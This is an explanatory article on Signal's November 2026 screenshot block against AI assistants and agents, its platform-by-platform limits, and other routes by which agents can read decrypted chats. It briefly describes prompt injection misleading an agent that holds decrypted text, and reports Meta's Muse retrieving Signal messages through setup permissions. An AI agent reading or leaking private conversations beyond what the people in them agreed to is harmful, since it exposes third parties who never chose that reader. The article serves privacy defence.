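# Why Signal's November 2026 screenshot block cannot fully stop AI agents from reading chats

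## How an AI agent can read an encrypted message, and what Signal announced

Signal is a messaging app from a nonprofit, the Signal Technology Foundation. It is known for strict privacy, and journalists and politicians often use it. On 20 November 2026 Signal announced that it would block screenshots of its chats on iPhones running iOS 27, and on Android phones when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. The block is meant to keep AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user across many apps, from copying private conversations. In the same announcement Signal called this remedy incomplete. It is incomplete because of the limits of what encryption protects.

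### Where end-to-end encryption stops

Suppose Anna writes to Ben on Signal that she has found a new job and has not yet told her employer. When she taps send, the app on her phone scrambles the text so that only her devices and Ben's can unscramble it. Signal and the internet providers that carry the message cannot read it, and neither can someone who breaks into Signal's servers and copies it. Ben's phone then turns the message back into ordinary text. This is called end-to-end encryption, which only the devices of the people in a conversation can undo.

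Ben cannot read encrypted data either, so his phone must decrypt the message before showing it. The encryption protects the message only until that point. The app then passes the text to the operating system, which draws it on the display. A preview may already have appeared in a notification. The app also keeps the message on the phone so that Ben can reread it later, and if he has linked a laptop to his account, the laptop decrypts and keeps a copy too. Anna's phone shows the same text in her chat.

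Software that reads Ben's screen therefore doesn't break any encryption. The anoni.net community pointed out in *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) that the operating system can access the same screen content as Ben. An assistant built into that system can read the chat as he does.

Encrypted messaging has always had this limit. Ben could always have photographed his screen or repeated the news to a colleague, and Anna trusted him not to. An AI assistant adds a reader that Anna did not choose and that Ben may barely notice. *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes an encrypted family group in which Uncle Dieter has his assistant summarise the chat. Dieter only wants a summary, but the whole group loses the protection of the encryption.

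Where the text goes next depends on the assistant. Many AI features need more computing power than a phone has, so they send their material to a server. In *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, said one of its main concerns was that content from a secure messaging app may leave the device without the user knowing. Processing the text on the phone avoids this, but it still gives a program outside Signal access to the text.

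### What the agents are for

In an interview with Nolan (2025), *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat*, Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker said that AI agents complete complex tasks for their users by drawing on many sources of data. To arrange a dinner with friends, for example, an agent would need the user's calendar, contacts and the messages in which the friends said when they were free. If those friends write on Signal, the agent would need access to the user's Signal messages.

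Whittaker objected in that interview that this kind of access lets the agent's maker see the messages and also gives attackers a way to reach them. Nolan describes prompt injection, in which a malicious website hides instructions that trick an AI into harmful actions. An attacker who could not break Signal's encryption might instead try to mislead an agent that already has the decrypted text.

Two kinds of agent can read encrypted messages, and they get access in different ways. An operating-system agent is an AI assistant built into a phone's or computer's system, such as Apple's Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, or Google's Gemini on Android. Users can call on these assistants from within other apps, without first copying anything between them.

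In the June press release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) gave the example of a user who reads a text message about a potluck with friends, brainstorms with Siri about what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Apple calls this ability to use what is on the screen Onscreen Awareness. Siri AI can also search a user's messages, emails and photos, as well as other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's search system. The beta version reached the public on 14 September 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026). In EFF's *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (2026), Thorin Klosowski judged the new Siri far more powerful than the old one, but with deeper access to the phone. Siri and Spotlight now share one interface, so the downward swipe that people once used only to search for an app or a contact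 also opens Siri.

Gemini's counterpart is screen context, which Google calls "Intelligent Screen Context." When the feature is on, Gemini can automatically determine when to use what is on the screen as context for a conversation. In an example from Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app*, a user asks what the image on the screen is, and Gemini checks the screen without further instruction. Google lists the text on the screen and a screenshot of it as separate options. A user can also provide this context manually by opening Gemini over another app and tapping a suggestion such as "Ask about…", after which Gemini uploads the information on the screen.

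Neither feature is on every phone. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and in June Apple said iPhones in the European Union would not have it at first. As of 29 November 2026, Siri AI worked in six languages, but screen context worked only in English. A Signal user whose phone has neither feature may still be writing to someone whose phone has one.

A third-party agent, by contrast, is one that the user installs and gives permissions to. Signal's announcement uses Meta's Muse as its example. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Paul (2026) reports in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, an investigation for Reuters, that agents of this type answer emails, book appointments and make purchases without step-by-step instructions,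 and that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Paul that Muse needs to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can enter other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

Those permissions can give an agent more access than users expect. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. Muse retrieved message text on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, using permissions it had received during initial setup. Roberts described the cases Reuters had collected as "isolated incidents". The test was small, and the testers asked Muse outright for the messages, but it is direct evidence that an agent on the market can read Signal chats. Paul published the findings two days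 before Signal's announcement.

### The precedent on Windows

Signal had blocked screen capture once before. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of a user's apps every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database. Microsoft withdrew the feature after a backlash over security, then brought back a revised version about a year later. Signal was not satisfied with the changes, and on 21 May 2025 it announced a setting called Screen security, on by default on Windows 11, in a blog post titled *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025).

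The setting uses a Windows feature that lets an app mark its window as protected content, the same marking that makes a film come out blank in a screenshot. Once Signal marked its own window this way, neither Recall nor the user could take screenshots of it. jlund conceded that some screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired sight might also stop working properly. Signal accepted these drawbacks because Microsoft had given app developers no finer control. jlund noted that Microsoft had already left the private windows of web browsers out of Recall by default, and said messaging apps deserved at least that much caution.

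Most of the post was about Recall, but jlund expected worse from AI agents with "pervasive permissions", which could break down the separation between apps and the operating system. jlund asked operating system makers for tools that let apps refuse such access, and rejected the idea that an AI model is safe merely because it runs on the user's computer. With the right permissions, a local model could scan someone's files and build a profile for advertisers. Reuter recalls that Signal staff repeated the warning about agents in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Germany.

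Recall takes screenshots continuously, whether or not the user wants anything from it. Apple and Google say Siri AI and Gemini read the screen to help with a question or conversation, so they should capture far less. But Gemini can determine automatically when a question requires reading the screen, and the user may not know which parts of the screen it captured.

### The announcement of 20 November 2026

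Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, presents the new measure as a repeat of the one on Windows. Signal now blocks screenshots inside the app on iOS 27, and on Android it blocks them when an AI assistant tries to capture the screen. *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the protection is on by default. Users can turn it off in the app's settings, but Whittaker warns that doing so may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own. Signal offers no equivalent on Macs. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomes the change as "a useful new barrier" that only requires users to update the app.

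Whittaker calls the arrival of agents in operating systems "an existential threat to Signal", and a year earlier she told Nolan that an agent's access to Signal messages "nullifies our reason for being". Google, Apple and Microsoft make the three major consumer operating systems, and an app like Signal has to run on them under whatever conditions they set. For more than a decade Signal has backed its promise of privacy with things that outsiders can inspect. Its code is open, and its encryption protocol is formally verified, meaning that there are mathematical proofs of its security properties. An agent in the operating system takes the text after all of that has worked correctly and sends it to whatever local database or remote server the agent is using at that moment, where Signal has no control over it. Signal can still vouch for its encryption, but it can no longer guarantee by itself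 that a conversation stays private, which is the reason the app exists.

Apple says that the search index behind Siri AI works entirely on the device, and that when a request goes to its servers, the user's personal data is neither stored nor made accessible to Apple or anyone else. It also says that outside experts can verify this. If Apple is right, a message that Siri AI reads is in much less danger than Whittaker's description suggests. Her complaint would still apply, though, because Anna and Ben would be relying on Apple's promise when they had meant to rely on Signal's. Whittaker argues that protected servers leave the provider to decide how much privacy users have.

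How much the assistants capture in practice is also somewhat uncertain. Whittaker begins the post by describing agents as "potentially capturing and storing" Signal data, but later says outright that they capture it. She writes that Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS because they could not learn from the available documentation how the agents work. This outside inspection gives good reason to believe that the assistants can take in a Signal chat from the screen, but much less basis for saying how often they do or how long a copy lasts.

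"Our remedy is also incomplete," Whittaker writes, since restricting screenshots does nothing about "other more sneaky ways" for agents to get at an app's data. She names files already on the device, notifications, the programming interfaces through which apps and the system exchange data, and the accessibility permissions that third-party agents such as Muse acquire during setup. To address these, she wants the system makers to give developers an opt-out and better documentation, and she is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are in talks with Signal. Microsoft and Google declined to comment to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, and Apple did not immediately respond.

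## What the block does on iPhone and Android, and how to check it

Signal now blocks screenshots by default only on iPhones running iOS 27. On Android, a freshly updated Signal still allows screenshots until it detects an assistant asking to read the screen. Some news reports gave the impression that the default block applies to every phone. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, wrote that Signal would by default stop people from taking screenshots "if they are using Google or Apple operating systems". Keverenge (2026) also does not distinguish between the two in the summary at the top of *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*.

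Updating the app, as Klosowski advises, therefore turns on the block immediately only on an iPhone with iOS 27. If Ben updates the app on Android and his screenshot still shows Anna's messages, the app is working as Signal designed it.

### Block Siri AI on iPhone

The iPhone setting is called Block Siri AI. Signal's developers added it to the app's source code on 2 November 2026, according to the source list of the anoni.net article *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*. Levytam (2026), in *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default to Keep Siri AI Out*, identifies Signal 8.37 as the version that blocks capture by default.

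Block Siri AI stops screenshots and screen recordings of Signal. It also hides chats in the App Switcher, the row of thumbnails that appears when a user moves between apps. Signal already had an iPhone setting for those thumbnails alone, Hide Screen in App Switcher, which is listed on its help page *Screen Security*.

The name is misleading in one respect, because the setting changes Signal and not Siri AI, which can still read other apps. The setting keeps Signal's messages out of any screen capture, whether by Siri or the phone's owner, and this should leave Siri AI nothing to read. Apple's separate Excluded Apps setting bars Siri from chosen apps, and an iPhone user can have both on.

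A blocked screenshot can still produce an image. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Pogorelec (2026) took a screenshot inside the app, and the image showed the Signal logo on a white background with no message text. Pogorelec does not name the phone, but the result fits an iPhone better, since an Android phone would normally have captured the chat unless Screen security was on.

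That test shows what happens when a person takes a screenshot. It is weaker evidence about Siri AI, which Pogorelec did not test, because Apple could in principle let its own assistant read the screen in a different way. The main reason to believe the block also works on Siri AI is that Signal chose it after its own forensic investigation of iOS. An independent test with Siri AI would still be useful.

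It is also unclear how the iPhone block works. Whittaker and anoni.net describe the setting's effect but not the technique behind it. If Signal relies on a workaround rather than a feature that Apple supports, an iOS update could break the block without warning. Signal's code is open, so programmers can check which it uses. Other users can repeat the screenshot test after each major iOS update.

Both accounts link the block to iOS 27, and neither mentions an exception for iPhones that run iOS 27 but cannot run Siri AI. If there is no exception, someone with an iPhone older than the 15 Pro can't take screenshots in Signal, even though the phone can't run the assistant the block is meant to keep out. The block does little to protect that person's contacts, and turning it off on such a phone would be much less risky than Signal's general warning suggests.

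Levytam reports that someone who needs a single screenshot can pause the protection in the iPhone app for 10 minutes. This is safer than switching it off, because people forget to switch things back on. The pause still opens the screen to every kind of capture, so Ben should not call on Siri from inside a chat until the 10 minutes are over. On Windows, jlund wrote, turning off Screen security always brings up a warning and requires confirmation, so that nobody does it by accident.

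### Screen security on Android

Signal's Android app uses Screen Security, a setting that existed long before this announcement. It blanks out the app's preview in the phone's multitasking view and prevents screenshots. Android Central's *How to enable Screen Security to prevent Signal previews from showing up* recommended it to keep messages out of that view, where someone else might see them by accident. Signal can now turn the setting on by itself.

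Suppose Ben has an Android phone with Gemini's screen context on and Signal's Screen security off. While reading a message from Anna, he asks Gemini a question, and Gemini requests access to the screen. Signal detects the request and turns on Screen security, which blocks screenshots everywhere in Signal on his phone until he turns it off again. Signal also shows him a prompt that lets him turn it off immediately. According to anoni.net, which cites the app's source code, the prompt won't appear again for 90 days.

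Because of the 90-day period, Ben doesn't have to answer the same question every time he uses Gemini. But anoni.net does not report what Signal does during that period if he has turned the setting off and Gemini asks again. Signal might leave Screen security off, in which case Gemini could read his chats for three months without any reminder to him. Or it might turn the setting back on without a prompt, and Ben would find that his screenshots had stopped working without knowing why. Signal says it wants to avoid that kind of confusion, so the first seems more likely. Someone who turns Screen security off to take one screenshot should turn it back on by hand. The sources describe a 10-minute pause only for the iPhone.

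A more serious uncertainty is whether the first attempt to read the screen succeeds, because Signal turns on Screen security only after detecting that attempt. Gemini gets nothing if Signal can act before Android answers, but if Android hands over the screen's contents before the setting takes effect, Gemini gets Anna's message once and fails only on later attempts. The anoni.net article gives the order of events in the app but not the outcome of that first read, and Whittaker does not address it either. Until that is known, it is safer to assume that the first read may succeed.

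Ben can avoid the problem by turning on Screen security before any assistant makes a request. The automatic response and the manual switch control the same setting, according to anoni.net.

### What the secure-window flag hides

An Android app can mark a window as secure with a flag called FLAG_SECURE, and the system then leaves that window's contents out of screenshots and recordings. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025), a post on Google's blog for Android developers, lists the flag among the security tools Google offers to app makers. Android apps usually use it to do what Screen security does. The flag applies to the whole window and makes no exception for the phone's owner, so it blocks Ben's own screenshots as well as Gemini's.

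An assistant may not need an image, though, because Gemini can also use the text on the screen. Apps normally give the system their text in a form that other software can read directly, so a block on images alone would leave the text readable.

Signal's choice of this flag suggests that it also withholds text from assistants, because a setting that let the text through would make little sense as a response to a request to read the screen. This is an inference, since Whittaker writes only of "screen data" and anoni.net describes the effect of Screen security in terms of screenshots.

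In Google's post, Manuel and Clifford also describe a further protection, in Android 16, against malicious apps that misuse accessibility features to read sensitive information. App makers would have less need for it if FLAG_SECURE already hid a window's text from all other software. Other programs on Android may therefore still be able to read a chat even if a screenshot of it comes out blank. This does not show that Gemini can read a protected chat, because its screen context uses a different route from accessibility features.

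### Why Signal treats the two systems differently

Signal could have turned on Screen security for all Android users from the start, but decided against it because users might not know why their screenshots failed. On many makers' versions of Android, though not on Google's Pixel phones, Signal can't reliably detect a screenshot attempt when screenshots are off. The user would get no usable picture and no message explaining why, and might reasonably conclude that the phone or the app was broken. *Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats* (vpnlab.io editorial team, 2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the approach works only where Signal can detect the assistant.

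This reason is about usability, and it leaves Android users with the weaker default. The iPhone block is on before any assistant tries to read the screen, so it does not depend on Signal noticing the attempt. On Android, users have no protection if Signal misses the attempt. Signal's explanation also applies less well to Pixel phones, where Signal apparently can tell that a user has tried to take a screenshot. Neither anoni.net nor vpnlab.io describes a permanent block for those phones.

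The Android design has the advantage of not affecting most people. Someone who never uses an assistant inside Signal can keep taking screenshots, whereas on iOS 27 Signal blocks them for everyone by default. People take screenshots of chats for ordinary reasons, such as keeping an address or saving evidence of a threat. Whittaker acknowledges this drawback when she complains that the system makers give developers no easy way to restrict AI access without "drastic compromises to the core user experience".

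Android users who rarely take screenshots lose little by turning on Screen security manually. The block then no longer depends on detection, and this setting is the closest Android option to the iPhone's default.

### Checking an iPhone

The phone needs iOS 27 and Signal 8.37 or later. The Block Siri AI setting is in Signal under the profile picture, then Settings, then Privacy. It should be on unless someone has turned it off.

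The next check is to take a screenshot of an open chat. The saved image should contain no messages, and may show the Signal logo on a plain background, as Pogorelec's did. Signal's thumbnail in the App Switcher should also hide the chat. If either shows message text, the block isn't working or someone has paused it. While the block is on, the user can't screenshot or screen-record anything in Signal.

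A more direct test is to open a chat with nothing private in it and ask Siri AI what is on the screen. If Siri repeats the messages, the block has failed. If it cannot, that suggests the block is working, though the user may have already excluded Signal in Apple's settings.

### Checking an Android phone

DoNews' *Signal 更新默认禁用截图，防范AI读取私密消息* (2026) dates the new behaviour to Signal 8.35.1. It is the only source for that version number, and it is a brief Chinese news item labelled as AI-generated. Installing the latest version is simpler than relying on the number.

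Screen security is in Signal's three-dot menu, under Settings, then Privacy. On this system, it is normal for the setting to be off. Signal may not have detected an assistant yet, or the user may have turned the setting off after a prompt. While it is off, a screenshot will show the chat as usual.

If the user turns the setting on and takes another screenshot, the phone should save no picture of the messages. Some phones may not explain why, which is the silent failure that worried Signal. The multitasking view should also show Signal blanked out. While the setting is on, the user can't take screenshots anywhere in the app.

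A user can test the detection by turning Screen security off, opening a chat with nothing private in it and asking Gemini about the screen. If Signal turns the setting back on, detection works for Gemini on that phone. If nothing changes, Signal may be unable to detect the request, Gemini may not have tried to read the screen, or an earlier refusal may have affected Signal's response. In each case, the remedy is to turn Screen security on by hand and leave it on.

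## Screens the block does not cover: Macs, undetected assistants and other people's devices

Even if Ben has made all of these checks on his phone, he may have Anna's messages open on a laptop, where Signal's protection may be weaker or missing. The new block also does nothing on a phone where Signal fails to detect the assistant, a phone with an old version of the app, or a phone that belongs to someone else in the chat. In each case, an agent can read the conversation through ordinary screen capture.

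### Macs

Signal's Mac app does not block Siri AI. According to the anoni.net article *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, Signal found no macOS programming interface that reliably stops screenshots. macOS offers protection only against continuous screen recording, but most agents read an app's data by taking screenshots.

Signal's desktop app runs on Electron, a toolkit for building one app for several operating systems. Electron has a single command for protecting a window from capture. On current versions of Windows, the command removes the window from captures entirely. On a Mac, it sets a window property called sharingType to "none". Apple's developer documentation says this property indicates how much access other programs have to the window's content, but JetBrains' *setContentProtection*, a reference page for the command, warns that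 newer Mac programs will capture the window anyway because of an intentional change in macOS.

Those newer programs use ScreenCaptureKit, Apple's current framework for capturing the screen. Orlov reports in *How apps hide windows from screen capture* that macOS 15, released in 2024, began combining all visible windows into one picture before ScreenCaptureKit captures it, so the setting no longer hides a window. Some older capture methods still leave the window out, but the Mac's own screenshot command captures it. Orlov's company makes an app that shows hints to candidates during online job interviews and tries to hide them from the interviewer, so it had a commercial reason to find a way around the change. It found none that Apple officially supports, which makes the account more believable. A developer on Apple's forum described the same failure in *On macOS 15.4+, NSWindow with kCGWindowSharingStateSharingNone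 still captured by ScreenCaptureKit* (2025).

These reports suggest that the setting doesn't reliably stop recordings either, which makes macOS look worse than it does in Signal's own account. In another forum thread, *ScreenCaptureKit sample initially omits application with NSWindowSharingType NSWindowSharingNone*, a developer found that a screen recording in QuickTime, Apple's media player, captured a protected window immediately. Apple's sample program left out the same window at first, then showed it after the developer changed an unrelated option. An Apple engineer replied that the company needed to investigate and asked for a bug report. Signal may be referring to a different protection, or macOS 27 may behave differently. Either way, Signal could not promise its users much based on a setting this inconsistent.

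Apple does not officially support screenshot blocking on the iPhone either. In *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, an Apple engineer told the developers of an iPhone chat app that there were no public interfaces for preventing screenshots. iOS can notify an app of a screenshot, but only after the phone has saved the picture. Some apps hide their content by placing it inside a password field, which iOS leaves out of screenshots. The engineer called this a side effect that Apple could change without notice. Unless iOS 27 added a public interface, Signal's iPhone block probably depends on a similar workaround, and Signal has found no reliable equivalent for the Mac. In *Are there any ways to prevent app record/capture on macOS*, another developer could not find even the screenshot notification on macOS, so Signal may not be able to detect a capture and react to it there, as it does on Android.

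If Ben has linked a Mac to his Signal account, Siri AI can read a chat on the Mac even while Block Siri AI is working on his iPhone. Signal's only recommendation for Mac users is to add Signal to Excluded Apps in the system settings.

Windows and Linux computers have gaps too. Orlov tested the Windows protection on Windows 11 and found that it blocked the usual ways of capturing a screen, but not PrintWindow, a function that makes a window draw itself into an image. Screen-sharing programs don't use PrintWindow, but an agent's developer could. On Linux computers that use the older X11 display system, any program with access to the display can read the pixels of any other program's window.

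### Android phones where Signal misses the assistant

An assistant that Signal never detects is a bigger problem than one that gets a single read before Screen security takes effect. Screen security stays off, no prompt appears, and the assistant can keep reading chats whenever the user calls on it.

Ben would have no sign that this was happening. His phone would look the same as if no assistant had tried to read the screen, so he can't take the absence of a prompt as evidence that his chats are private. anoni.net warns that detection may fail on some models, but does not name any.

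Signal may detect Gemini without difficulty on phones other than Google's Pixels. On many of those phones, Signal is known to have trouble noticing when a person tries to take a screenshot, but detecting an assistant's request is a separate matter.

### Old versions and disabled settings

Older versions of Signal have no Block Siri AI setting on iOS 27, so Siri AI can read chats on iPhones that support it. On Android, older versions of Signal don't respond to assistants, though users can turn on Screen security manually. People who put off app updates, or whose phones no longer get them, may not know they lack the protection.

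Signal announced its screenshot block 67 days after the Siri AI beta reached the public, so even people who updated at once had been without it for a while. The update cannot retrieve anything an assistant captured in that time.

Other people will turn the block off because they want to take screenshots. Signal warns them of the risk but doesn't warn their contacts, who share it. Old messages are also at risk, because an assistant can read whatever is on the screen. If Ben turns the block off today and scrolls back to find an address, the assistant could capture something Anna wrote two years ago.

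### One exposed device in a group

One unprotected device is enough to expose a conversation. Anna's settings do not protect her messages on Ben's phone. jlund wrote that the Windows setting "is local to your computer", and Signal's help page says that Screen security on phones prevents screenshots only on the user's own device. A single capture includes only the messages on the screen at that moment, but repeated captures or one long scroll through the chat can include far more.

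Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University of Meknès, writes in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that a careful user can refuse to give an agent access to sensitive apps, but the recipient may have one running, and the sender has no way to know. Asking may not help, since the recipient might not know either. Benamar recalls that in July 2025 Google gave Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android by default, and that many users learned of it only from an email.

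A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly the risk grows with the size of a group. Suppose each device has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, independently of the others. One device is then safe with probability 0.95, and *n* devices are all safe with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one is exposed is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For ten devices, the chance that none is exposed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the chance that at least one is exposed is about 40 percent. The last column of the table counts only the other people's devices, on the assumption that Anna has made her own completely safe.

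| Devices in the chat | Chance that at least one is exposed | The same, if Anna's device is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 20 | 64% | 62% |

Anna halves the risk in a two-person chat by securing her own device, but she barely changes it in a group of twenty. The chance of at least one exposed device passes 50 percent at fourteen devices. Linked computers add to the count, so ten people who each use Signal on a phone and a laptop have twenty devices between them.

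Nobody has measured the 5 percent figure, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 percent per device, a group of twenty would have an 18 percent chance of at least one exposed device. "Exposed" means only that an assistant could read the chat, and it may never do so.

Treating each device's exposure as independent is a simplification, because people in a group tend to resemble each other. A family may all use iPhones and live in the same country, and a company may give all its staff the same laptop. Someone who neglects updates on a phone probably neglects them on a computer too. When exposures cluster, the chance that at least one device is exposed is lower than the formula gives, but if one is exposed, others are more likely to be exposed too. In the extreme case, where ten devices are either all exposed or all safe, the chance of at least one exposure is 5 percent instead of 40. The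 formula is more accurate for a large group of people who hardly know each other.

The same resemblance can also change the 5 percent figure. It might be much lower in a group of activists who have agreed to turn on every protection, and it could be far higher among English speakers with new iPhones and an outdated Signal.

### Where the assistants could read screens in late November 2026

Many Signal users could not have used either assistant's screen reading in late November 2026. Apple limited Siri AI to certain iPhone models and restricted it on iPhones in the European Union. As of 29 November, it also did not work for anyone whose Apple Account region was mainland China, according to anoni.net. Besides iPhones, Siri AI was available on Macs with macOS 27.

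The device and Siri both had to be set to the same supported language. Apple listed six, including Japanese and Korean but not Chinese, and its pages for Hong Kong and Taiwan showed the same six. These conditions apply only to the settings, so someone in Taipei who keeps an iPhone in English could have Siri AI while chatting in Chinese. anoni.net does not report how well the assistant would understand the messages.

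As of 20 October, Google listed the Gemini mobile app as available in parts of East and Southeast Asia including Hong Kong, Japan, Macau, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but not in mainland China. anoni.net does not list the Android models that support screen context.

On 29 November, screen context, Gemini's automatic reading of the screen, still worked only in English. Users can still ask manually with "Ask about…", even if they have turned off both screen context options, so Gemini may still be able to read a chat on a phone set to German.

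These limits greatly reduce the number of exposed devices, but Anna can't use them to judge her own risk unless she knows her contacts' phones, locations and languages. A group spread over several countries is exposed if even one member has a supported phone. Apple and Google can add languages and regions at any time, without any change to Signal.

### Copying by hand and by software

Signal's block is useful mainly against copies that nobody meant to make. It cannot stop a recipient who wants to copy a message. Orlov points out that hiding a window from capture software has no effect on a phone camera or a capture card, a device that records the signal on its way to a monitor.

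Ben chooses to copy a message when he photographs it, but he may share one with an assistant without deciding to. Suppose Anna has written to him about her new job and then asked when they should meet for dinner. Ben asks Gemini for a restaurant near the place she mentions, and it reads the screen, including the news about her job. He may not realise that he has shared that news.

Choosing trustworthy friends protects Anna less here. She can judge whether Ben keeps secrets, but she would also have to judge how he has set up his phone. In a group of twenty, an assistant may still read the conversation even if everyone is discreet. Reuter notes that this applies to political groups, companies and public authorities as much as to families.

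Copies can also outlast disappearing messages, which Signal deletes from the devices in a chat after a chosen time. Signal can't delete an image or text that another program has already stored. Pogorelec notes that Microsoft's Recall may keep the content of disappearing messages. A friend can keep a message by photographing the screen, but Recall can save every message that appears there without the friend thinking about it.

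The difference is smaller for assistants that read the screen only to answer a request. If the assistant's maker keeps none of the text, a single request is more like Ben reading a message aloud to someone than like a permanent record of the chat. It becomes more like Recall if he asks often or the assistant stores what it reads.

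## Routes that need no screenshot: files, notifications and system interfaces

Signal's block only stops software from capturing Signal's window. An agent can still learn what is in a chat from files on the phone or computer, from notifications and, with some apps, from a search index.

The evidence for these routes varies widely. EFF has described how Gemini can read Signal notifications on Android, while Whittaker says only that agents "could potentially" gain access through the file system.

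### Signal's message database on a phone

Signal stores Ben's messages on his phone in an encrypted database. This encryption is separate from the end-to-end encryption that protects messages on their way to him. The operating system protects the database key, which is also on the phone because the app needs it every time Ben opens Signal.

iOS and Android also sandbox each app, which means they give it a private storage area and block other apps from reading the files there. No ordinary setting or permission lets Ben override this, so a third-party agent that he installs on his phone can't open Signal's database. The main exception is a phone on which the owner or an attacker has removed the system's restrictions.

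The sandbox is a weaker safeguard against an operating-system agent. Apple and Google write the rule and the software that enforces it, so they could give their own assistants access that they deny to other apps, and Signal could not prevent it. But Whittaker does not say that Siri AI or Gemini has used such access, or that Signal's forensic investigation found signs of it. The assistant would also need the key to the database, so Apple or Google would have to bypass two protections that they built for all apps. On current evidence, this is the least likely way for an assistant to read a Signal chat on a phone.

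### Weaker separation on computers

Desktop operating systems traditionally let programs share access to the user's files. On Windows, a program that Ben starts can normally open any file that Ben can, including other programs' files. Programs from Apple's Mac App Store run in a sandbox, but many Mac programs come from elsewhere and do not. macOS asks the user before an unsandboxed program opens files in certain places, such as the Documents and Downloads folders. A permission called Full Disk Access lifts most of these limits at once.

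An agent on Ben's laptop might therefore reach the folder where Signal keeps its data. Signal encrypts its database there too, so a copy of the file alone would be unreadable. But the key is on the same computer, and its safety depends on how well the operating system protects it from other programs running under Ben's account. This protection is weaker than on a phone, where other apps cannot reach the file.

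EFF's guide *How to: Use Signal*, last reviewed in June 2026, advises people who use Signal on a computer to set a strong login password and encrypt the disk. Both help if someone steals the laptop, but they do little against an agent that Ben has installed himself, because the disk is unlocked for the programs he runs while logged in.

Muse retrieved Signal messages from an Apple laptop in the Reuters test, but it may have read them from the screen, so the result does not show that an agent can open Signal's database.

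### Copies outside Signal

Agents can access some Signal content much more easily once it has left the app. Suppose Anna sends Ben a photo of her new contract and he saves it to his phone's photo library. Signal's encryption does not cover the saved copy, and a disappearing-message timer will not delete it. Any app with Ben's permission to see all his photos can open it, and people routinely give that permission to photo editors and social media apps. Siri AI can search the photo library as a standard function.

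The same applies to a PDF that Ben downloads from a chat, or a conversation he copies into a document. On a computer, these files often end up in the Downloads folder, where an agent that sorts or summarises documents is likely to look. The agent needs no special access to Signal, and may have no way to detect that the file came from an encrypted chat.

A backup made by Signal is safer than a saved photo because Signal encrypts it with a key that the user has to keep. An agent that finds the backup cannot read it without that key. But if Ben has typed the key into a notes app or photographed it, an agent with access to his notes, photos and files might be able to read the backup.

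These copies are a more realistic concern than the database, because reading photos and documents is an ordinary function of an assistant and requires no flaw in Signal or the operating system. But they contain much less, since most messages never leave Signal as files. An agent with access to Ben's photos might see Anna's contract without seeing anything she wrote about it.

### The ChatGPT plug-in for Apple Messages

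A product for another encrypted messaging app shows what an agent can do with direct access to the messages on a computer. On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced a plug-in that connects ChatGPT to Messages, Apple's messaging app, on the Mac. In the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* (2026), Martin Shelton writes that ChatGPT can use the plug-in to read, summarise, draft and send messages. The user can approve each message before it goes out or let ChatGPT send them automatically. The plug-in works in ChatGPT's desktop app, in the ChatGPT Work agent and in Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software.

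Apple's iMessages are normally end-to-end encrypted, as Signal messages are. ChatGPT gets the text after the Mac has decrypted it, and only one person in the conversation has to agree to this.

OpenAI told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that message content is stored on the user's computer, not on OpenAI's servers, though users can choose to save conversation data to the cloud. But a model that runs on OpenAI's servers would still have to receive the text to summarise it, even if OpenAI deleted it immediately afterwards.

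The plug-in is good evidence that a major AI company considers access to private messages a normal feature to offer, but it is much weaker evidence about Signal. Shelton does not say which macOS permission the plug-in needs, and found it unclear how Apple was involved, if at all. ChatGPT might read the files where Messages stores its history or use some other interface. Signal has its own database with its own encryption, so a method that works for Messages may not work for Signal.

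If someone built a similar tool for Signal's desktop app, Ben could connect it without Anna's agreement, and the screenshot block would not stop it.

### How message text gets into notifications

Notifications are a more direct route, because Signal itself gives the text to the operating system. When Anna's message reaches Ben's iPhone, a small part of Signal decrypts it in the background so that the phone can show her name and words without Ben opening the app. The developer Rosyna Keller, quoted in *Notifications Privacy* (2026), explains that iOS then saves the decrypted notification in its own database.

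Signal does not control the phone's notification database, as a criminal case in the United States showed. The FBI recovered Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone even though the app was no longer on it. According to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* (2026), the copies came from that database. The FBI recovered only incoming messages, which fits this explanation, since a phone does not notify its owner about sent messages.

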